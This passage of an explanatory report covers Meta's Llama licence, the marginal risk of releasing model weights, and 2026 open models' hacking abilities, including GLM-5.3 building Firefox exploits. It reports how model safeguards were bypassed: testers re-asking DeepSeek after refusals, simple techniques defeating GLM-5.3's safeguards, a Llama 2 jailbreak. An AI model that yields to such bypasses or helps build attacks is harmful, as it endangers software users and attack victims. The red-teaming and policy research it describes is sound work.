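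Joelle Pineau, then a vice-president of AI research at Meta, also doubted that the researchers had achieved much with 100,000 military dialogue records, when most models train on trillions of tokens. That comparison is misleading because the trillions of tokens are for pretraining, which Meta had already done. Meta used only 27,540 examples for the first step of its own fine-tuning. The small dataset is therefore weak evidence that ChatBIT was a poor model, though the paper offers little evidence that it was good.

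Three days after the Reuters report, Meta announced its support for US national security uses of Llama. Fortune pointed out that the licence still banned military applications. Meta was free to make exceptions to its own terms, so in practice the ban lets it decide which armed forces have its permission. The US exception makes it hard to read the ban as a judgement that the models are unfit for military work.

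### Four obstacles to enforcement

Meta has to learn of a breach before it can enforce the licence. In its FAQ, Meta confirms that it cannot see what people type into a downloaded model or what the model answers, unless they publish the text or send it to Meta. It therefore depends largely on other people to report violations, and the acceptable use policy gives an email address for doing so. Meta could learn about ChatBIT because the developers wrote a paper about it, but someone who uses Llama 2 to write fraudulent emails has no reason to disclose that use.

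Meta then has to identify the user. This was easy with ChatBIT, whose developers put their names on their paper. It is much harder with an anonymous spammer, who could have given a false name on the download form or got the model from someone else.

Even in a case as public as ChatBIT, reports disagree about the base model. Reuters named it as Llama 2 13B, but The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions* calls it "Llama-13B", which would normally mean the first Llama. Meta released the first Llama under different terms, for non-commercial research only, so a lawyer would need to establish which model was used before deciding which agreement to rely on.

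The third obstacle is that Meta may lack the legal right to enforce the agreement. Suppose a student gets Llama 2 on a memory stick from a stranger and never clicks "I Accept". Under the agreement, anyone who uses or distributes the models accepts its terms. If the stranger included the agreement, as Meta requires, and the student read it, Meta has a reasonable argument that the student accepted by running the model. That argument is much weaker if the stranger left the agreement out, because courts generally expect people to have had some notice of the terms that bind them.

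Meta might not need a contract if it owns a copyright in the weights. Copying them without permission would then be an infringement, and the student's only permission would come from the licence. But it is doubtful whether copyright covers weights, because American copyright protects the work of human authors, and software sets the weights automatically during training. Meta could reply that its staff chose the training text, the model's design and the settings. The licence does not resolve this, since it covers whatever "intellectual property or other rights" Meta has in the models without specifying any. Trade secret law is unlikely to help Meta, because it gave the weights to the public.

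| | Copyright covers the weights | Copyright does not cover the weights |
|---|---|---|
| **The student accepted the licence** | Meta can sue for breach of contract, and perhaps for infringement | Meta can sue for breach of contract |
| **The student never accepted it** | Meta can sue for infringement, even if the student did nothing on the list of forbidden uses | Meta probably has no claim |

Having no contract is therefore the student's safest position against Meta if the weights are unprotected, but the riskiest if they are protected. Meta's code for running the model is easier to protect because it is ordinary software, but the student can run the model with another program.

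Finally, Meta needs an effective remedy. It can terminate the licence and demand deletion, but it cannot check whether the student kept a copy. Damages would also be hard to win, since the licence sets no fixed penalty and Meta, having given the model away, would struggle to show what it lost when someone used it to write spam. The licence sends all disputes to the courts of California, whose judgment would be unlikely to stop the Academy of Military Science from using ChatBIT.

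Meta has a better chance of enforcing the licence against copies on public websites. It can ask Hugging Face to remove an offending model, as it did when the first Llama leaked, and the site may comply without a court order. Meta's position is strongest against an established company that sells a Llama product under its own name. That company probably clicked "I Accept", has money to pay damages, and would have to rebuild its product if a court ordered it to stop using Llama. It is also among the least likely to break the terms, because it has lawyers who read licences.

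## How much risk releasing weights adds

Criminals were writing fraudulent emails and breaking into computers long before Meta published Llama 2. If someone commits a crime with a downloaded model, the release may have made no difference, because the same person might have used another tool. The marginal risk of a release is the harm it adds to what would have happened anyway:

$$\text{marginal risk} = E[H \mid \text{release}] - E[H \mid \text{no release}]$$

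Here $H$ is the total harm over some period, and $E$ is its average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. People who use the model to prevent harm reduce the first term, so the marginal risk can be negative.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose hackers try to break into small firms 1,000 times a year and succeed 5% of the time, and each break-in costs $20,000. A developer is deciding whether to publish a model that is good at finding security flaws. All the figures here are invented.

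| Situation | Attempts | Success rate | Break-ins | Harm | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No release | 1,000 | 5% | 50 | $1,000,000 | – |
| Release; only attackers use the model | 1,200 | 6% | 72 | $1,440,000 | +$440,000 |
| Release; defenders use it to stop a third of those break-ins | 1,200 | 4% | 48 | $960,000 | −$40,000 |
| Release; defenders stop only a sixth | 1,200 | 5% | 60 | $1,200,000 | +$200,000 |

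In the last row, investigators might find the model on every attacker's computer and blame it for all $1.2 million of harm, although the release added only $200,000. If a rival had already published an equally good model, the release would have added no harm, because without it both sides would have used the rival's model and the harm would still have been $1.2 million.

A rare disaster can outweigh everything in the table. Suppose the release also creates a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an attack that costs $1 billion. That adds $1 million a year to the expected harm. But a first year without such an attack would be very little evidence that the danger isn't real, because the year would almost certainly pass without one either way.

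### The case for release

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and others set out a way to assess marginal risk. They ask anyone who warns about open models to describe a specific threat, say how serious it already is and how well existing defences handle it, and show what open models add. The last two steps are to consider how easily people could defend against the new risk and to state any assumptions. They applied this method to earlier studies of phishing, disinformation, biological weapons and other threats, and concluded that the research was too thin to establish how much risk open models added.

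Supporters of release usually rely on three claims:

1. Attackers can already get similar help from other models or from the internet.
2. Attackers also need things a model cannot supply, such as a laboratory.
3. Defenders can use the model too.

Meta made much the same case in Mark Zuckerberg's July 2024 essay, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He wrote that people should start by asking whether a model helps someone do more harm than they could with information quickly found through a search engine. He argued that if everyone has models of a similar generation, governments and large institutions can keep smaller attackers in check because they have more computing power. He also doubted that secrecy would keep weights from hostile states, which could steal them.

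### The case against release

The main objections to releasing weights are that people can remove a model's safeguards, run it where nobody can monitor it, and keep it even if the developer regrets the release. The UK AI Security Institute describes all three in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and also credits open models with real benefits.

These objections apply to every model whose weights are public, but they do not make every release dangerous. A model that could only write poetry would not need monitoring. How much the objections matter depends on what a model lets people do that they could not already do unsupervised by other means. Most of the disagreement is therefore about what a model can do and what alternatives people already have, and the answer for one model may not hold for the next.

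### Llama 2 in 2023

When Llama 2 was released, attackers already had plenty of alternatives. OpenAI had been selling access to GPT-4, a much stronger model, since March 2023, and copies of the first Llama had been circulating for over four months. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration reviewed the risks of open weights in 2024. According to *Public Safety*, a chapter of its report, no model of that time, open or closed, gave people more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than they could find online.

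Someone with a recipe for a pathogen still faces the large obstacle of producing it, which takes expertise and laboratory equipment. Hackers already had free tools such as Metasploit, a widely used program for testing known attacks, and NTIA suggested that some would not bother to add a language model. It thought open weights might help attackers most with phishing and other ways of tricking people.

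Defenders gained mainly through research. NTIA credits Llama 2 with enabling studies of the kind of fine-tuning Meta did, which used human preference comparisons. Security firms could also adapt open models to detect threats without sending sensitive data to another company. But NTIA cautions that many developers do their most effective cyber defence work internally, so these gains may have been modest.

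The objections to releasing weights all applied to Llama 2, but the model could do little that was dangerous, even with its refusals removed. It was also soon outdated, and attackers who had kept copies could get better models elsewhere.

NTIA cites a method of bypassing safeguards that researchers discovered on Llama 2 and that also worked on GPT-4 and Claude. Testing Llama 2's own abilities would not have revealed this risk to other models.

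### The strongest open models of 2026

By 2026, open models had become much better at hacking. AISI gave models 70 short tasks, some that a person with little security experience could do and others that needed an expert. It also put them in simulated networks, where they had to plan and carry out a long attack by themselves. Attacking one of these, a corporate network, required 32 steps that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours.

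*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gives a second estimate for GLM-5.2, one of the same models. GLM-5.2 comes from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, which uses the name Z.ai abroad. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers the model's successor, GLM-5.3, using an index compiled by the research group Epoch AI.

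| Source | Open model | Test | Closed models at a similar level | Time behind them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber tests | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
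| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Epoch's cyber index | The best closed models of the time | 6 to 7 months |

In 2025, AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months between open and closed models. A gap of any size means that closed models could do the same things first, but attackers can't necessarily get similar help from them, because the companies that run them can refuse requests and ban customers. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic restricted its strongest hacking model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing, so most criminals could not simply buy the help that an open model of similar ability would give them.

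Open models were also cheaper to run. One long run in a simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The open models' safeguards hardly interfered with the tests. DeepSeek's model sometimes refused a task, but AISI got past this by asking again a few times.

Attackers still faced obstacles. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps in the corporate network and then stalled. Real companies often have staff who try to stop attacks, but this network had none. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 got further in tests by the security firm Irregular. It completed 3 of 13 simulated attacks at least once, Irregular's best result for an open model. An attack that works only occasionally can still be useful to a criminal who can make many attempts.

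Defenders also benefited. Zhipu says it used GLM-5.3 to find 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, some of them about 40 years old, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). Zhipu rated 1,097 of the flaws as medium to high severity. Hugging Face had also used GLM-5.2 to investigate an attack after other models refused to help.

However, some of these flaws would have been found without open weights. Users of Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities through Project Glasswing. If we exclude harm that attackers could have done with closed models, we must also exclude benefits that defenders could have gained from them, and defenders generally get access more easily. Open weights probably help defenders most when they cannot afford a closed model, cannot send their data to another company or cannot get into a restricted programme.

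### Documented misuse

NTIA reports one suspected case in which Llama 2 "may have helped" attackers obtain employees' login details. The attackers could probably have done this without Llama 2, since people had been stealing passwords for decades and GPT-4 was also available.

The evidence is better for CopyCop, a Russian influence network that runs fake news websites. In 2024, the security company Recorded Future reported that CopyCop was using OpenAI's models to rewrite articles from real news outlets and give them a political slant. In September 2025, the company reported that the network had moved to uncensored versions of Llama 3 on its own servers and had created at least 200 new websites since March.

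CopyCop could already produce this kind of propaganda before it adopted Llama. It could have stayed with OpenAI's models and opened new accounts whenever the company banned the old ones. It could also have hired writers, as Russia's Internet Research Agency did before the 2016 US election, but that would have cost more. With Llama, it no longer depended on a company that could see its prompts and cut it off.

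Meta's own contribution was probably smaller still, because the French company Mistral and China's Alibaba had published models that could do the same work. CopyCop would likely have used one of those if Meta had kept Llama 3 closed, though it would have had more trouble if nobody had published a capable model. The marginal risk of one release can therefore be close to zero even when open models as a group add a real risk.

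Criminals did not need Llama for similar work either. In July 2023, the month Meta released Llama 2, the security company SlashNext described WormGPT, a chatbot sold to criminals for writing scam emails. Its seller said it used GPT-J, an open model from 2021. Buyers could have written the emails themselves or disguised their requests to ChatGPT, but WormGPT saved them time and could help those who wrote English badly.

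The Chinese military chatbot ChatBIT is another documented use of a Llama model against Meta's terms, though Meta dismissed the model's importance.

Closed models have also helped attackers. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, mentions Anthropic's report that attackers used Claude in what the company called the first AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign. Anthropic discovered the campaign and banned the accounts involved. If the attackers had used a private copy of an open model, its developer would have had no accounts to ban or records to search.

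This also makes documented misuse a poor measure of all misuse. Researchers learned about WormGPT because someone advertised it, but most criminals have no reason to reveal which model they use. The real number of cases is almost certainly higher, though we don't know by how much.

### The dispute over GLM-5.3

Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. The company had specifically trained the model to find security flaws, and it delayed publishing the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Selected security partners could use the model in the meantime.

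The extra work did not produce strong safeguards. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that simple techniques bypassed the safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's safeguarded Claude models. In another comparison, GLM-5.3 built working exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*).

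Fasano and colleagues concluded that the release of GLM-5.3 had significantly increased what attackers could do. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu and has a commercial interest in the case for guarded models. However, CAISI also judged GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model for cyber work, and Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that defenders can benefit from it.

Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, took the opposite view on 6 October. More than a month after Zhipu published the weights, he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos Preview had leaked in April, because the leak would have increased attacks by speeding up an existing trend. He also criticized people who had predicted crippling attacks on the internet, saying their prediction looked likely to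 fail.

Lambert returned to the subject on 30 October in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), where he quotes some of the warnings he had in mind. The podcast host Rob Wiblin had said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of Mythos. Anthropic had written that the effects of such abilities spreading "could be severe".

Lambert's evidence is stronger against some of these warnings than against others. If GLM-5.3 had helped someone shut down banks or power grids across a country, the public would have noticed even if nobody knew which model the attackers had used. A rise in ordinary break-ins would be much harder to see, because victims may take months to discover them and investigators often cannot tell whether an attacker used AI.

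Suppose, to invent a figure, that investigators can identify the model behind one serious attack in ten. The chance that they would trace none of ten such attacks is

$$0.9^{10} \approx 35\%$$

so an absence of reported cases would be weak evidence that there had been none.

### The October vulnerabilities

Later in October, software companies disclosed so many serious flaws that some people began calling the month "Black October". Silcock (2026), in *Is this the new cyber normal?*, lists problems in the code-hosting service GitLab, the hosting company Railway and the AI tool LiteLLM, among others. In one case, someone posted Linux vulnerabilities in the wrong group chat.

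The most important was PHP2Shell, a pair of critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* (Sabin, 2026) reports that an OpenAI model found them, so their discovery cannot be blamed on GLM-5.3. OpenAI said it had found them before attackers did, according to *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026). The case is mainly evidence that closed models can help defenders and that widely used software still contains serious flaws for AI to find.

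Lambert largely stood by his earlier argument but said he was nervous about it. He expected an expensive change in how companies build and repair software, and was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for that. He also gave more credit to people who had warned of a period of instability without predicting collapse. He mentioned a suspected large theft at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, but noted that thefts have always been common in the industry, so this was poor evidence of a new trend.

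Saxe, who used to lead AI security work at Meta, worries about open models for a different reason. He argues that no single task holds most cybercriminals back, so they could benefit from a private assistant that helps with many tasks. Small savings at each stage of a crime could add up to a large one, even if the model never found a flaw as serious as PHP2Shell. This is plausible, but it is a forecast about criminals' behaviour that tests of single exploits cannot confirm. Saxe also discusses why AI has so far favoured defenders in the ChinaTalk interview *cyber apocalypse now*.

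### Epoch AI's Firefox experiment

Mozilla publishes changes to Firefox's code before users receive the finished update. During this interval, called the patch gap, an attacker can study a published fix, work out the flaw it corrects, and attack people who still have the old version.

In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could exploit it. For each of six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, they gave the model only information that was public when that version came out, and up to 48 hours to build a web page that could steal a file from a visitor's computer.

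The model succeeded with all six versions, in as little as 12 hours. The visitor did not have to click on anything. A published fix was often only a starting point, because Firefox has several layers of protection. To attack the newest versions, the model also needed a separate, unpublished flaw. The researchers reported that flaw to Mozilla, Firefox's maker, which fixed it on 27 October.

Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, but the researchers spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work as a whole, or at least $16,700 for each of the six versions. Much of the money went to preliminary tests and to building a realistic environment for the experiment. A new attacker would have to do some of this work, but a criminal group could pay for it once and reuse it for later versions.

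The team again spent about $100,000 trying the same approach on Google Chrome, but it failed. Ament and colleagues do not take this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better instructions or a stronger model might succeed. They mention Kimi K3.1 Pro, another Chinese model, which looked stronger at this kind of work in early tests and whose weights were due in early November.

That schedule also affects how much risk GLM-5.3 added. If Kimi K3.1 Pro would have given attackers the same abilities about two months later, releasing GLM-5.3 brought the danger forward by about that long. Two months can still matter when companies are hurrying to fix their software. Small advances can also add up over many releases, as OpenAI's researchers warned when they tested gpt-oss.

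The researchers told GLM-5.3 that the task was a security exercise, but otherwise behaved like attackers. Neither Zhipu nor any company that hosted the model for them stopped the work. Hosts can monitor their customers even when a model's weights are public, so this failure was partly the companies' choice. Better monitoring would have stopped careless attackers who use a hosted copy, but not those who run their own.

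Lambert pointed out that finding an exploit is one of several steps in an attack, and that the attacker would still have to get people to visit the malicious page. He is right that the experiment did not include the other steps. But criminals already have ways to lure people to web pages, and building the exploit used to be the difficult part because, according to Ament and colleagues, it took considerable time and expertise, or special access to a leading closed model.

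### Measurements and inferences

The two sides disagree less about the test results than about what follows from them.

| What researchers or reporters established | What people infer from it |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of Firefox | Criminals are doing the same, or soon will |
| GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 simulated attacks at least once | It could break into companies that have active defenders |
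| Simple techniques usually got past GLM-5.3's safeguards | The release significantly increased attackers' abilities |
| An OpenAI model found the PHP flaws | AI helps defenders more than attackers |
| Nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October | Few such attacks had happened |
| Open models trailed closed ones by 4 to 7 months in cyber tests | Defenders have about that long to prepare for each new ability |

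Nobody has measured the marginal risk of GLM-5.3. Ament and colleagues say they make no claim about whether open models help attackers or defenders more overall. Simply comparing break-ins before and after August 2026 would not settle the question, because closed models were improving at the same time and companies were finding and fixing more flaws.

The Firefox result weakens one argument for release, NTIA's 2024 suggestion that hackers might not think open models worth the effort. That was reasonable at the time, but a model that can produce a working browser attack for about $1,000 is probably worth the effort to many of them. How many will try, and how many victims they will reach before updates arrive, is still a matter of judgement.

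### The NTIA's advice in 2024

President Biden had asked for the NTIA's review in an executive order of October 2023. In July 2024, the agency advised the government not to restrict the publication of model weights for now. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions now or to rule them out for future models. It recommended that the government collect evidence about the risks, compare it with agreed warning signs, and be ready to act, including by limiting access to some models.

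NTIA had several reasons to wait before restricting open weights. Attackers could already get many tools without open models, and researchers had not established how much more these models helped. Open weights also let outside researchers test a developer's safety claims and let firms build their own defences. But NTIA accepted that people could remove safeguards and that nobody could feasibly reverse a release.

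This conclusion was sensible for Llama 2 and its contemporaries, which could do little. But it depended on the government noticing when conditions changed, and for hacking they clearly had changed by the autumn of 2026. Restrictions may still not be the right response, because the most capable open models for hacking now come from China, and an American rule about publishing weights would not bind Chinese developers such as Zhipu.

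### American policy in 2026

The Trump administration has generally favoured open models. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged American companies to develop them, partly so that people abroad would not come to depend on Chinese ones. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order on catastrophic risks from AI, which led to a plan for companies to voluntarily let the government test advanced models for cybersecurity risks.

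*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the plan who said it would exempt open-weight models. They described the framework in early August, before the White House had made it public. It would focus on the strongest products of American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Open models were cheaper and generally less capable, and the administration wanted to avoid rules that might help China win the technology race.

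That reasoning was soon out of date. Nine days after the article appeared, Zhipu announced GLM-5.3, which scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws. Axios reports that this was better than Anthropic's Fable 5. Zhipu's model did less well on other security and coding tests, according to SC Media, so the CyberGym score alone overstates how close the two were. But the result showed that it was no longer safe to assume an open model was weak.

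Timing also makes the exemption hard to defend. Nobody can recall published weights, so a test of an open model has to come before publication to be of much use. CAISI tests open models, but it published its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, three weeks after Zhipu released the weights. Defenders can learn from such a report what to prepare for, but it cannot change who has the model.

A better argument for exempting small developers is that many open models are modest variations on existing ones, so testing every version would cost a lot and find little. The government could instead test only models above a certain level of ability, whether open or closed. That would include a model like Muse Spark Open if it were capable enough, but exempt most fine-tuned copies of Llama.

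Congress may take up the issue next. On 2 December 2026, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). The group said that companies across many industries benefit from these models, including through lower costs. Its members buy and sell software, so they have an interest in cheap models, but hospitals, schools and other organisations that use them also save money.

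### Export controls

The US government has already tried to control who can use a closed model. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one living in the United States. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality at login, so it disabled both models for everyone. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes the episode.

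Nobody could carry out such an order for Llama 2, because Meta does not control the copies. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints. One possible chokepoint is the supply of advanced chips, which developers need to train large models. Another is the period before publication, when a company still has the only copy of its weights.

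The strongest case for controls is that they could give defenders more time, even if they only delayed foreign developers. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as a period in which defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws. If chip controls lengthened that period from five months to ten, more people would have fixed versions of their software by the time attackers had a comparable open model.

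The evidence that they can do this is mixed. In January 2025, the Commerce Department put Zhipu on its Entity List, which requires companies to get a licence before supplying it with American technology. Zhipu still produced GLM-5.3 the following year. It might have done so sooner without the restrictions, but the gap AISI measured shortened over the same period.

A column in Lawfare calls the attempt to keep dangerous models from criminals "an unwinnable battle". It argues that governments should prepare for a time when anyone can run a model as capable as Mythos on a desktop computer, and should put less effort into export bans and more into securing government and private systems.

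Better security would help against every attacker, including those who use closed models or no model at all. Drawing on the Firefox experiment, Ament and colleagues recommend that developers keep security fixes private until they are ready to send them to users, and then deliver them faster. Firefox and Chrome already issue updates every week, but GLM-5.3 built an attack in less than two days.

Controls are compatible with better security, but they can hinder defenders. When Anthropic disabled its models in June, it cut off customers who were using them to find and repair flaws, as well as anyone misusing them. A hospital with a downloaded model could have kept working. Officials who restrict closed models therefore need to consider whether they are pushing honest users towards open ones, whose use neither the government nor the developer can see.
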